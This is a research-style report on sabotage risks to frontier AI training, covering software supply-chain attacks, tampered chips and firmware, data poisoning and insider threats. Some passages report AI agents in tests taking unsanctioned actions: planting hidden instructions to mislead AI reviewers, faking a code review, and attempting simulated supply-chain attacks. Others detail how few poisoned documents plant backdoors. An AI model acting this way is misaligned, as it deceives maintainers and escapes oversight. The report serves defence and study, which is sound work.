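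An AI cluster might recover faster than an airline because its machines are nearly identical, in one place, and can often be reinstalled over the network. The faulty Falcon update also affected only Windows, which few training clusters use. But unlike CrowdStrike's customers, a company that has been attacked has to find out what else the attacker changed and which backups are clean before it can restart. Maersk's ten-day recovery and that of CrowdStrike's customers suggest that a destructive update would set an AI developer back by days or weeks if its code and checkpoints survived.

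### How AI changes the cost of these attacks

The XZ Utils attack took years of careful human work, both to write useful code and to invent people to vouch for it. AI systems can now do both with far less human work. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent with internet access offered a software project a change containing hidden instructions meant to mislead any AI that read it. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the agent then used a second agent that pretended to have reviewed the code. This resembles the way Jia Tan's supporters pressured Collin.

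Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real harm from them. Nobody had told the agents to take these actions, but Willison finds the behaviour unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

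In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than the company's earlier models did. The targets were simulated open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

This is good evidence that a current model will sometimes attempt such an attack without a human expert directing it, but weaker evidence of how often Astra would do so in ordinary use. Socket also describes a different simulation, in which Astra's conduct drew 34 serious warnings and Sol's drew 73 over 54,218 tasks. A model's behaviour seems to depend heavily on the setting. AISI's simulations also can't show how often such attacks would fool real maintainers.

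Criminals and states already use AI for parts of this work. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's assessment that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like and helping North Korean hackers disguise them. The security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious packages in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to Business Standard. These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI rather than other causes, such as better detection.

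AI also gives defenders less time to install security updates. An update reveals the flaw it fixes, and LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use this information to build a working attack before most users have updated. The company plans to send fixes for its most serious flaws privately to organisations before releasing them publicly. Everyone else has more reason to update quickly, although quick updating also spreads malicious releases.

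### Which defences would have stopped these attacks

Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of the source code and build system that produced a package. Before installing the package, a customer's software can check that both are the expected ones. This check catches a package that an attacker uploads from their own machine using a stolen publishing password.

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then rebuild a program and compare the result with what the supplier published. A difference means that something changed the program between the source code and the published file.

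Pinning means listing the exact version of each package to install, ideally with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that a new release isn't installed automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March had no pin and installed the newest version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that users of its official ready-made image, which pins its dependencies, were not affected.

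In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group and watches for trouble before sending it to everyone else. Customers can get a similar benefit by refusing any package less than a few days old. PyPI recommends such a waiting period, for example three days.

The table below judges whether each measure would have stopped each case, assuming that the customer or supplier had actually used it.

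| Case | Signed provenance | Reproducible build | Pinned version | Staged rollout or waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No | Yes | Only until the next upgrade | No |
| NotPetya | Unclear | Unclear | Only until the next upgrade | No |
| XZ Utils | No | Partly | Only until the next upgrade | Yes |
| PyTorch-nightly, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if longer than five days |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
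| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike (accident) | No | No | Not available to customers | Yes |

Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have stopped most of the attacks on AI software, because researchers or users found the malicious releases within hours. It would not have stopped SolarWinds, whose malware stayed hidden for about nine months, or NotPetya, whose makers put their back door into M.E.Doc more than two months before they used it. A delay also helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages, but the March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because a developer had installed the malicious release. Waiting can also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises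 pairing it with a tool that lets security updates through early.

Linux distributions try new versions in test releases before they give them to most users, and Freund found the XZ Utils back door at that stage. Comparing the release files with the public source code would also have raised questions, since part of the malicious code was only in the release files. It would not have revealed everything, because the attacker, Jia Tan, could change the source code too. The release had a valid signature because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer.

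Signed provenance failed at TanStack. The attackers got their code into the project's own release system, which then issued genuine certificates for the malicious packages. The Hacker News quotes a researcher who called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with genuine certificates. The certificates accurately recorded where the packages came from, but the attackers had compromised the build system. A rebuild on a separate system would probably have produced a different file, but few customers make that comparison, and suppliers of closed software such as SolarWinds rarely give them the source code they would need.

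Companies also sometimes relax these controls or have not yet applied them to every device. OpenAI says it was already introducing a waiting period for new packages when the TanStack attack happened. It says the new settings would have blocked the malware, but the two affected devices did not have them yet. LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. In the week of the October attack, the company relaxed that rule to publish updates faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

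## Tampered chips, firmware and control equipment

Checks on software rely on the chips and firmware of the machine that runs them, so someone who has altered those parts can evade the checks. Public reports describe far fewer cases of this than of malicious software packages, and some of the best-known claims of such tampering are unproven.

### From design to maintenance

Nvidia designs its accelerators with specialist software and some circuit blocks from other companies. A dishonest engineer or supplier could add a hidden function that every chip would carry. Comparing a finished chip with its design would not reveal it, because the flaw is in the design. A reviewer would have to find it among the H100's 80 billion transistors. A famous precedent for tampering at the design stage is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought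 in 1970. For decades it sold weakened machines to foreign governments so that the agencies could eavesdrop on them.

Factories, mostly TSMC's in Taiwan, then print the circuits in silicon. An insider there could change the pattern. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers built a chip to prove that a tiny added circuit could give an attacker control, but no case of sabotage by this route has been publicly confirmed. Inspectors can grind a chip down, photograph its layers under an electron microscope and compare them with the design. In a 2023 test on four chips, researchers in Germany found 37 of 40 deliberate mismatches this way. But the method destroys the chip, the test chips had much larger features than current accelerators, and customers don't have Nvidia's design files.

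Contract manufacturers mount the chips on circuit boards alongside parts from dozens of other companies, and load the firmware. A worker or subcontractor could add or swap a component. Inspectors can find an added part by comparing X-rays and photographs of the board with a trusted one, but they are much less likely to spot a swapped part that looks identical to the genuine one.

Anyone who handles the crates during shipping could open them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe US National Security Agency (NSA) staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance devices and sending it on. Tamper-evident seals and a firmware check on arrival make such tampering harder.

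Maintenance lasts for years and involves the most people. Technicians replace boards and update firmware, and some manufacturers can log in remotely. Comparing serial numbers and firmware versions with the owner's records would catch an unrecorded swap, but not a technician who used an authorised change to do harm.

### The pager attack in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same moment. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

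The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said that a Hungarian company had made them under licence. Reuters found that the explosive was inside the battery packs and that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport-style scanners without finding it.

The attack on Hezbollah proves that a state can pass sabotaged hardware through a commercial supply chain to a suspicious customer, who may use it for months without noticing. It is weaker evidence that the same could be done with AI servers, because Hezbollah was buying a cheap device through obscure intermediaries, which let the attackers supply the whole product themselves. A large AI developer buys from a few well-known companies, so an attacker would have to get inside one of them or reach the goods in transit.

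Buyers on the black market are more exposed to tampering because they have little way of knowing who handled the hardware before them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers legally import accelerators into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China.

### Firmware and management controllers

Almost every server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, open its console and replace its firmware. It keeps working when the server is shut down. An attacker who controls it can disable the features that check the server's startup, change data on its disks and spread disruptive instructions through the network, according to NSA (2023) guidance issued jointly with CISA.

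The controller runs independently of the server's operating system, so security software on that system can't monitor it. Malicious code in the controller's firmware may remain after the operating system is reinstalled or even after the disks are replaced, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. Removing the code requires restoring the firmware.

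In June 2025 CISA (2025) confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware for these controllers from the American company AMI, and added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw, says that no management controller had appeared in the catalogue before. CISA's alert does not identify the attackers or any damage they did.

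Many controllers are also badly protected. The security company Lava found 36,872 that could be reached from the public internet, and about two-thirds gave out data derived from a password before anyone had logged in, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). In August 2026 the researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in eight suppliers' products, most of them unpatched. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports his estimate that an intruder on a company's internal network could now get into about a third of its controllers without cracking a password, up from an earlier figure of 12%.

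Neither study measured how many frontier training clusters are exposed. A careful operator keeps the controllers on a separate network, but companies that rent their accelerators have to trust the provider to do this. Express Computer notes that a customer with a whole server to itself may still share the provider's management network with other customers, so an attacker who compromises one controller could in theory reach the other customers' machines.

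Confirmed sabotage through a controller is rare. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described one case, iLOBleed, malware that infected the management firmware of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and repeatedly wiped their disks. It also faked firmware updates, so an administrator could believe an update had removed it.

### The disputed Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The chips supposedly gave the attackers access to the servers through the management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

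Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

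In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the attack was technically possible by demonstrating a small implant that interfered with the controller firmware on a Supermicro board. But nobody has publicly produced a board that Chinese operatives altered. If 30 companies had received such boards, including some with excellent security laboratories, at least one board would probably have come to light by now. An operation against one or two targets is harder to rule out, though there is no public proof of that either.

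### The dispute over controls in exported chips

The maker of a chip could also build in a way to track it or turn it off, perhaps because its government required this. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

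Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors and do not let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) quotes the reply and notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator gave no technical evidence in its statement, so the allegation remains unproven.

China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. When it restricted imports of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, experts suggested it wanted to help its own chipmakers, gain leverage in trade talks or reduce security risks, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

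The regulator's statement referred to calls in Congress for exported chips to report their location. Supporters want this because smuggling is hard to police. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but it can look closer only if someone else holds its identity key.

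A location check can only show the government that a chip has moved, whereas remote disabling would let it make a smuggled or stolen chip useless. That would deter theft more strongly, but it would also be much more dangerous for legitimate owners. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for officials, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

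Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers don't want chips that the US government can turn off. The argument is still a good one, because anyone who stole the keys to a universal switch could disable every chip that had it, probably including those in American data centres. A location check is safer as long as a failed check only prompts an inspection. If failure automatically disabled the chip, an attacker could shut down honest customers' chips by interfering with the check.

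Even without a kill switch, customers depend on Nvidia for the firmware its chips run. A malicious or faulty update could disable the chips, although customers usually decide when to install one.

A US House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what the bill would require. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional press release, describes location verification as mandatory.

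By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that this version would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring. In November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

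On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. When Nvidia introduced it in 2025, the company stressed that the software was optional and could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU worked. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible before the new requirement was announced.

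### Foreign-made power and cooling controllers

Backup batteries, transformers, chillers and coolant pumps have their own controllers, and few countries make all of this equipment. American data centres use some Chinese electrical equipment, and Chinese ones have bought American and European equipment. A supplier who can log in to fix a fault can usually also turn the equipment off.

In November 2024, during a commercial dispute, someone remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States from China. Inverters convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. Reuters reported the incident in May 2025, along with a more alarming claim that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. That claim came from two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The remote shutdown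 is therefore much better evidence than the claim about hidden devices.

Equipment bought from a friendly country can still be attacked. Stuxnet's makers attacked German controllers in Iran, and no public evidence suggests that the manufacturer helped them. In March 2022 the security company Armis reported serious flaws in backup power units from APC, a brand of the French company Schneider Electric. That month CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected backup power units, often through unchanged factory passwords.

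A dense training hall can overheat within minutes if its coolant stops flowing. Accelerators slow down or switch off when they get too hot, so the most likely result is an outage with limited permanent damage. Operators can reduce the risk by blocking suppliers' remote access except during repairs and by fitting safety cut-outs that work without the network.

### What the available checks miss

Measured boot records what a server runs as it starts. Each piece of firmware computes a digital fingerprint of the next piece and sends it to a security chip before handing over control. The chip replaces the value it holds with a fingerprint of that value and the new fingerprint combined. A change at any step therefore alters the final value, and later software can't set it back. But the record is reliable only if the first piece of code hasn't been tampered with, and it covers only the parts the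 designers chose to measure.

In firmware attestation, a device signs measurements of its firmware with a secret key and sends them to another computer, which compares them with the expected values. Nvidia offers this daily or on demand through its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service for Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, can use the service but not this check.

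A pass means only that the firmware matches what Nvidia approved, not that it is safe. If an intruder altered the firmware before Nvidia recorded the expected values, as the SolarWinds intruders altered Orion before its maker signed it, every affected chip would pass. The check also relies on Nvidia's own service, so it does little to reassure a government that suspects Nvidia. It doesn't detect an extra component elsewhere in the server, either.

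Opening and examining a random sample of machines can reveal tampering that attestation can't detect. If a share p of a large delivery has been altered and the buyer examines n machines, the chance of finding at least one altered machine is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the inspectors always recognise tampering. If an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 servers, examining 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker altered only five, the chance falls to about 14%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread tampering but can easily miss a few altered machines, which may be enough to disrupt a synchronous training run.

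Buying from a second supplier keeps one bad product from stopping everything, but it is expensive when developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips. It also protects less than it seems to, because competing products often rely on the same chip manufacturer or firmware. TSMC makes accelerators for both Nvidia and its main rival, AMD, and several server brands use AMI's management firmware. A buyer who wants independent suppliers has to check who made the chips and firmware in each server, as well as the server's brand.

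## Covert damage to training data, code and weights

A training run can finish on time, with its error falling as expected, and still produce a damaged model. Falling error means the model is getting better, on average, at predicting text like its training data, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves in rare situations or how good it would have been without interference.

### What can be wrong with a finished model

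Banerjee and Aarne divide model sabotage into loss of ability, efficiency and reliability. A model that loses ability reasons less well or knows less. One that loses efficiency may give equally good answers but needs more computation for each. If it writes 1,200 words of reasoning where 1,000 would do, its owner pays roughly a fifth more per answer.

An unreliable model sometimes fails at things it can usually do, and these failures can matter more than test scores suggest. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54%. A test of single steps would show a drop of two percentage points.

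Planted behaviour, which Banerjee and Aarne call subversion, can be a bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A biased model leans the same way in every conversation, so evaluators can find the bias by asking about the subject repeatedly. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A secretly loyal model would need no trigger and would pursue the attacker's aims in many situations while hiding that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models aren't capable of this but may be soon.

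They rank all three kinds of sabotage as easier to carry out than subversion. They also group attacks by the access an attacker needs. Anyone can publish text online that might end up in pre-training data. Post-training data, the smaller set used to turn the raw model into a useful assistant, comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Insiders are more dangerous because they can also learn how the developer filters its data.

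The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement. It seems right for an attacker inside the company, but experiments suggest that an outsider may find it easier to plant a simple backdoor than to reduce a model's general ability.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

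The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Even so, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger showed clearly degraded text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

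Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of limited use to an attacker. The study did not test more complex behaviours or whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

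Later experiments support the main finding but suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in an AI agent during fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But no attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more.

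Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive further training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of prompts with the more effective of two triggers, and on 10.5% with the other.

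A backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training. But when the researchers reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the more effective trigger with so few poisoned documents.

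It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. After post-training, about 40% of a planted preference for one company over its rival survived in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% survived in one with 709 million. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, and neither trained a model close to frontier size.

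The attacker also has to get the poison into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting there, because most pages don't accept comments and developers' filters discard most of the rest. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts. The researchers think automated posting could manage this, although they only simulated the process. A campaign that large might attract attention.

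Filters make poisoning harder, but they would need to be extremely accurate to prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, the attacker would need to supply 250,000 to get that many past the filter, which is still less than 0.001% of the data. Some poison is also very hard to recognise. They cite a post-training experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when its instructions explained exactly how the attack worked.

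Making a model worse at everything takes far more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small models on data containing a controlled share of corrupted text. They then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The constants change with the size of the model and how long it has trained.

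The damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, so a larger dataset requires more poisoned text. Corrupting 0.1% of 100 trillion tokens would take 100 billion tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An outsider would therefore struggle to hold back a rival's AI programme by poisoning public web data.

There is little evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne cite the case of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and the attack weakened the model's safeguards but not its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that nobody has yet established whether tampering with a model's development is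 feasible in practice, and notes that some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

### Interference with training code and weights

An attacker inside the developer's systems can do damage without poisoning the data by changing the training program, which affects both how fast the run goes and how much the model learns from each step. At least one insider is known to have interfered with training, an intern whom ByteDance dismissed for it in 2024.

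Even a modest slowdown can add days or weeks to a training run. A run planned for 90 days would take 100 days (90 ÷ 0.9) if it lost 10% of its throughput, and 112.5 days if it lost 20%. A developer knows roughly how fast its chips should run, so a steady loss of this size would probably prompt an investigation.

A run can also keep its normal speed while the model learns less from each step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) simulated this by introducing errors into a GPU's calculations about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the affected models were only about as good as undisturbed models had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault had set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The researchers deliberately made faults far more common than in real clusters, so these figures show the potential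 effect of repeated corruption, not developers' normal losses.

Finished weights are vulnerable too. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a "model swap", in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the genuine one with it. The defence is a digital fingerprint, a short value computed from the model file. If any part of the file changes, so does the fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint of the approved model and regularly compares it with that of the model serving users. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with.

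### Why natural faults complicate diagnosis

Chips sometimes give a wrong answer without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to this fault in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). That is one every nine days, and at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every day and a half. Google estimated that such faults occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models.

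Counting faults is therefore a poor way to detect sabotage. If natural faults occur at random and average six in 54 days, nine or more will occur by chance in about 15% of 54-day periods, so a count that high is weak evidence of an attack.

Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one, then compared the results. The errors often came in bursts, and one server ran correctly for 450 steps before its model began to differ from the healthy server's. During pre-training, the faulty servers' error curves looked almost identical to the healthy server's, even though the models' weights drifted apart.

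Fine-tuning on most of the faulty servers did little harm to the models' abilities, and their answers usually differed no more than if the training data had been in a different order. But one model scored zero on a reading test after its error jumped near the end of training. These were short experiments on single servers with random faults, so they are only slightly reassuring about sabotage, where the attacker chooses what to change. They also show that a normal training curve doesn't prove the calculations were right.

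An abnormal curve doesn't prove sabotage either. In the simulations by Altenbernd and colleagues, some faults caused brief jumps in error that looked just like those in ordinary training. Bad data, poor settings and flaws in the model's design can also cause such jumps.

Engineers can narrow down the cause of a wrong result by repeating the calculation on other machines. If it goes wrong on only one chip, the likely cause is that chip or its firmware. If every machine with the same version of the training program gives the same wrong answer, the cause is probably in the software, though it may be an ordinary bug. To establish that someone caused the error deliberately, investigators need records of who changed the code, data or settings, and when.

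### How developers can detect the damage

Provenance records help developers find poisoned data and limit its effects. For each web document, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where it came from and when the developer collected it. For text written by AI, the developer should record which model wrote it. The developer should also log every change it makes to the data. If a source later proves harmful, engineers can find everything that came from it. If they also logged the order of training, they can find the step at which the model was first trained on data from that source. A document with an accurate record can still be poisoned, so developers need filters as well. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to test whether the filters catch them.

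Repeating calculations can reveal errors in the training run itself. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that repeats the latest training step when it finds an unusually large change to the weights. This restored damaged runs to the quality of undisturbed ones and slowed training by only about 1%.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the calculations most vulnerable to faults and monitors others, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. That would add about 1.5 to 6 days to a 90-day run. Both teams tested their methods with artificial faults on models of about 1.3 billion weights or fewer, so the slowdown and accuracy at frontier scale are unknown.

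These methods target accidental faults. Altenbernd and colleagues did not introduce new errors when they repeated a step, but tampered code could give the same wrong answer twice, which is why fast16's victims could not rely on a second computer in their own network. To guard against sabotage, the second calculation should run on separately managed machines with independently checked code.

Ma and colleagues propose adding a spare group of machines that repeats the work of a different group at each step and compares the results. In a cluster of 100 groups, one spare would add about 1% to the hardware and could check every group once in 100 steps. It would catch persistent corruption fairly quickly but could easily miss a single wrong step. They recommend repeating the work because checksums built into the calculations did not detect the faults reliably in their tests.

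Developers can also compare a training run with its predicted learning curve. They train a series of small models, measure how the error falls as the models and datasets grow, and use this to forecast the error that the large model should reach at each stage. A run that falls steadily behind the forecast deserves investigation. The comparison helps detect sabotage that slows learning or reduces the model's general ability, but the small runs must use trusted code and data, or the same damage may distort the forecast.

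Learning curves and standard tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

In an independent evaluation, people who did not train the model test it on systems the training team doesn't control. They can find lost ability by comparing the model with earlier versions, and unreliability by repeating long tasks many times. Banerjee and Aarne consider tests of a model's answers inadequate for finding backdoors and want evaluators to examine the weights as well. Examining the weights can reveal some backdoors that ordinary tests miss, but it is expensive at frontier scale, and an attacker may have designed the backdoor to resist it.

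Some planted behaviours may get past all of these checks. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a deployed agent can do, for example by giving it few permissions and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Such limits can stop a harmful action even if nobody has discovered the trigger, but they offer little protection against a model that performs worse than it should.

### Recovering from a clean checkpoint

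The amount of work lost to corruption depends partly on which checkpoints survive. Suppose corruption enters a 90-day training run on day 30 and engineers find it on day 60. If they have a clean checkpoint from day 30, they lose 30 days of work and the run finishes on day 120. If no clean checkpoint survives, they have to start again, so they lose all 60 days and the run finishes on day 150. Both figures leave out the time needed to investigate and restart.

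Whether a clean checkpoint exists depends partly on how often the developer saves one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving a full record of every training step would probably create major storage problems. Weekly checkpoints are much more practical. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights typically takes about 14 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training. Thirteen weekly copies would need about 180 terabytes, which is little for a company that can afford such a run. With weekly copies, the developer might also lose up to a week of training from before the corruption.

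An intruder who can alter the training run may also be able to delete or replace its checkpoints. Developers can protect some copies by keeping them in a separate location, on storage that doesn't allow changes, and by requiring more than one person to approve a deletion. They can use signed fingerprints to check whether a checkpoint has changed since they saved it, but not whether the model was already corrupt when they did.

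Engineers therefore need evidence about the state of the run at each checkpoint, including test results and the versions of the code and data used. Without it, they may have to return to an earlier checkpoint than necessary. If the latest checkpoint they could vouch for was from day 20, they would lose 40 days instead of 30.

Developers also have to remove the cause before resuming training, or the restarted run will be damaged in the same way. If other models were trained on text the corrupted model generated, they may have to check and retrain those models too.

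## Insiders who sabotage or are made to

An insider threat is harm done through someone with legitimate access, whether they act willingly, for a bribe, under threat or because someone has deceived them. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The company had given him a login and permission to run programs on its machines.

### Why legitimate access defeats outer defences

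Passwords, firewalls and locked doors keep out unauthorized people, so they do little against an engineer whose job is to change the training code. Monitoring is also difficult, because engineers stop programs, delete data and edit shared code every day, and a harmful command can look like a routine one.

An insider may also help investigate their own attack. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his administrator access to steal company data. He then joined the team investigating the theft while anonymously demanding almost $2 million from his employer. A US court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023.

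### How an employee comes to do harm

An aggrieved employee acts alone, usually after something has gone wrong at work. Managers often know about it, so they have some chance of noticing the danger.

A recruited agent works for an outside party, for money or out of conviction. Saudi officials paid Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, for information about users who criticised their government. A US jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man.

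Coercion can turn a loyal employee into a threat years after they passed security checks. In 2004 a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the officials to help steal £26.5 million. A state could coerce an employee by threatening relatives who live under its control. An employee can also do harm unknowingly, as whoever carried Stuxnet into Natanz may have done.

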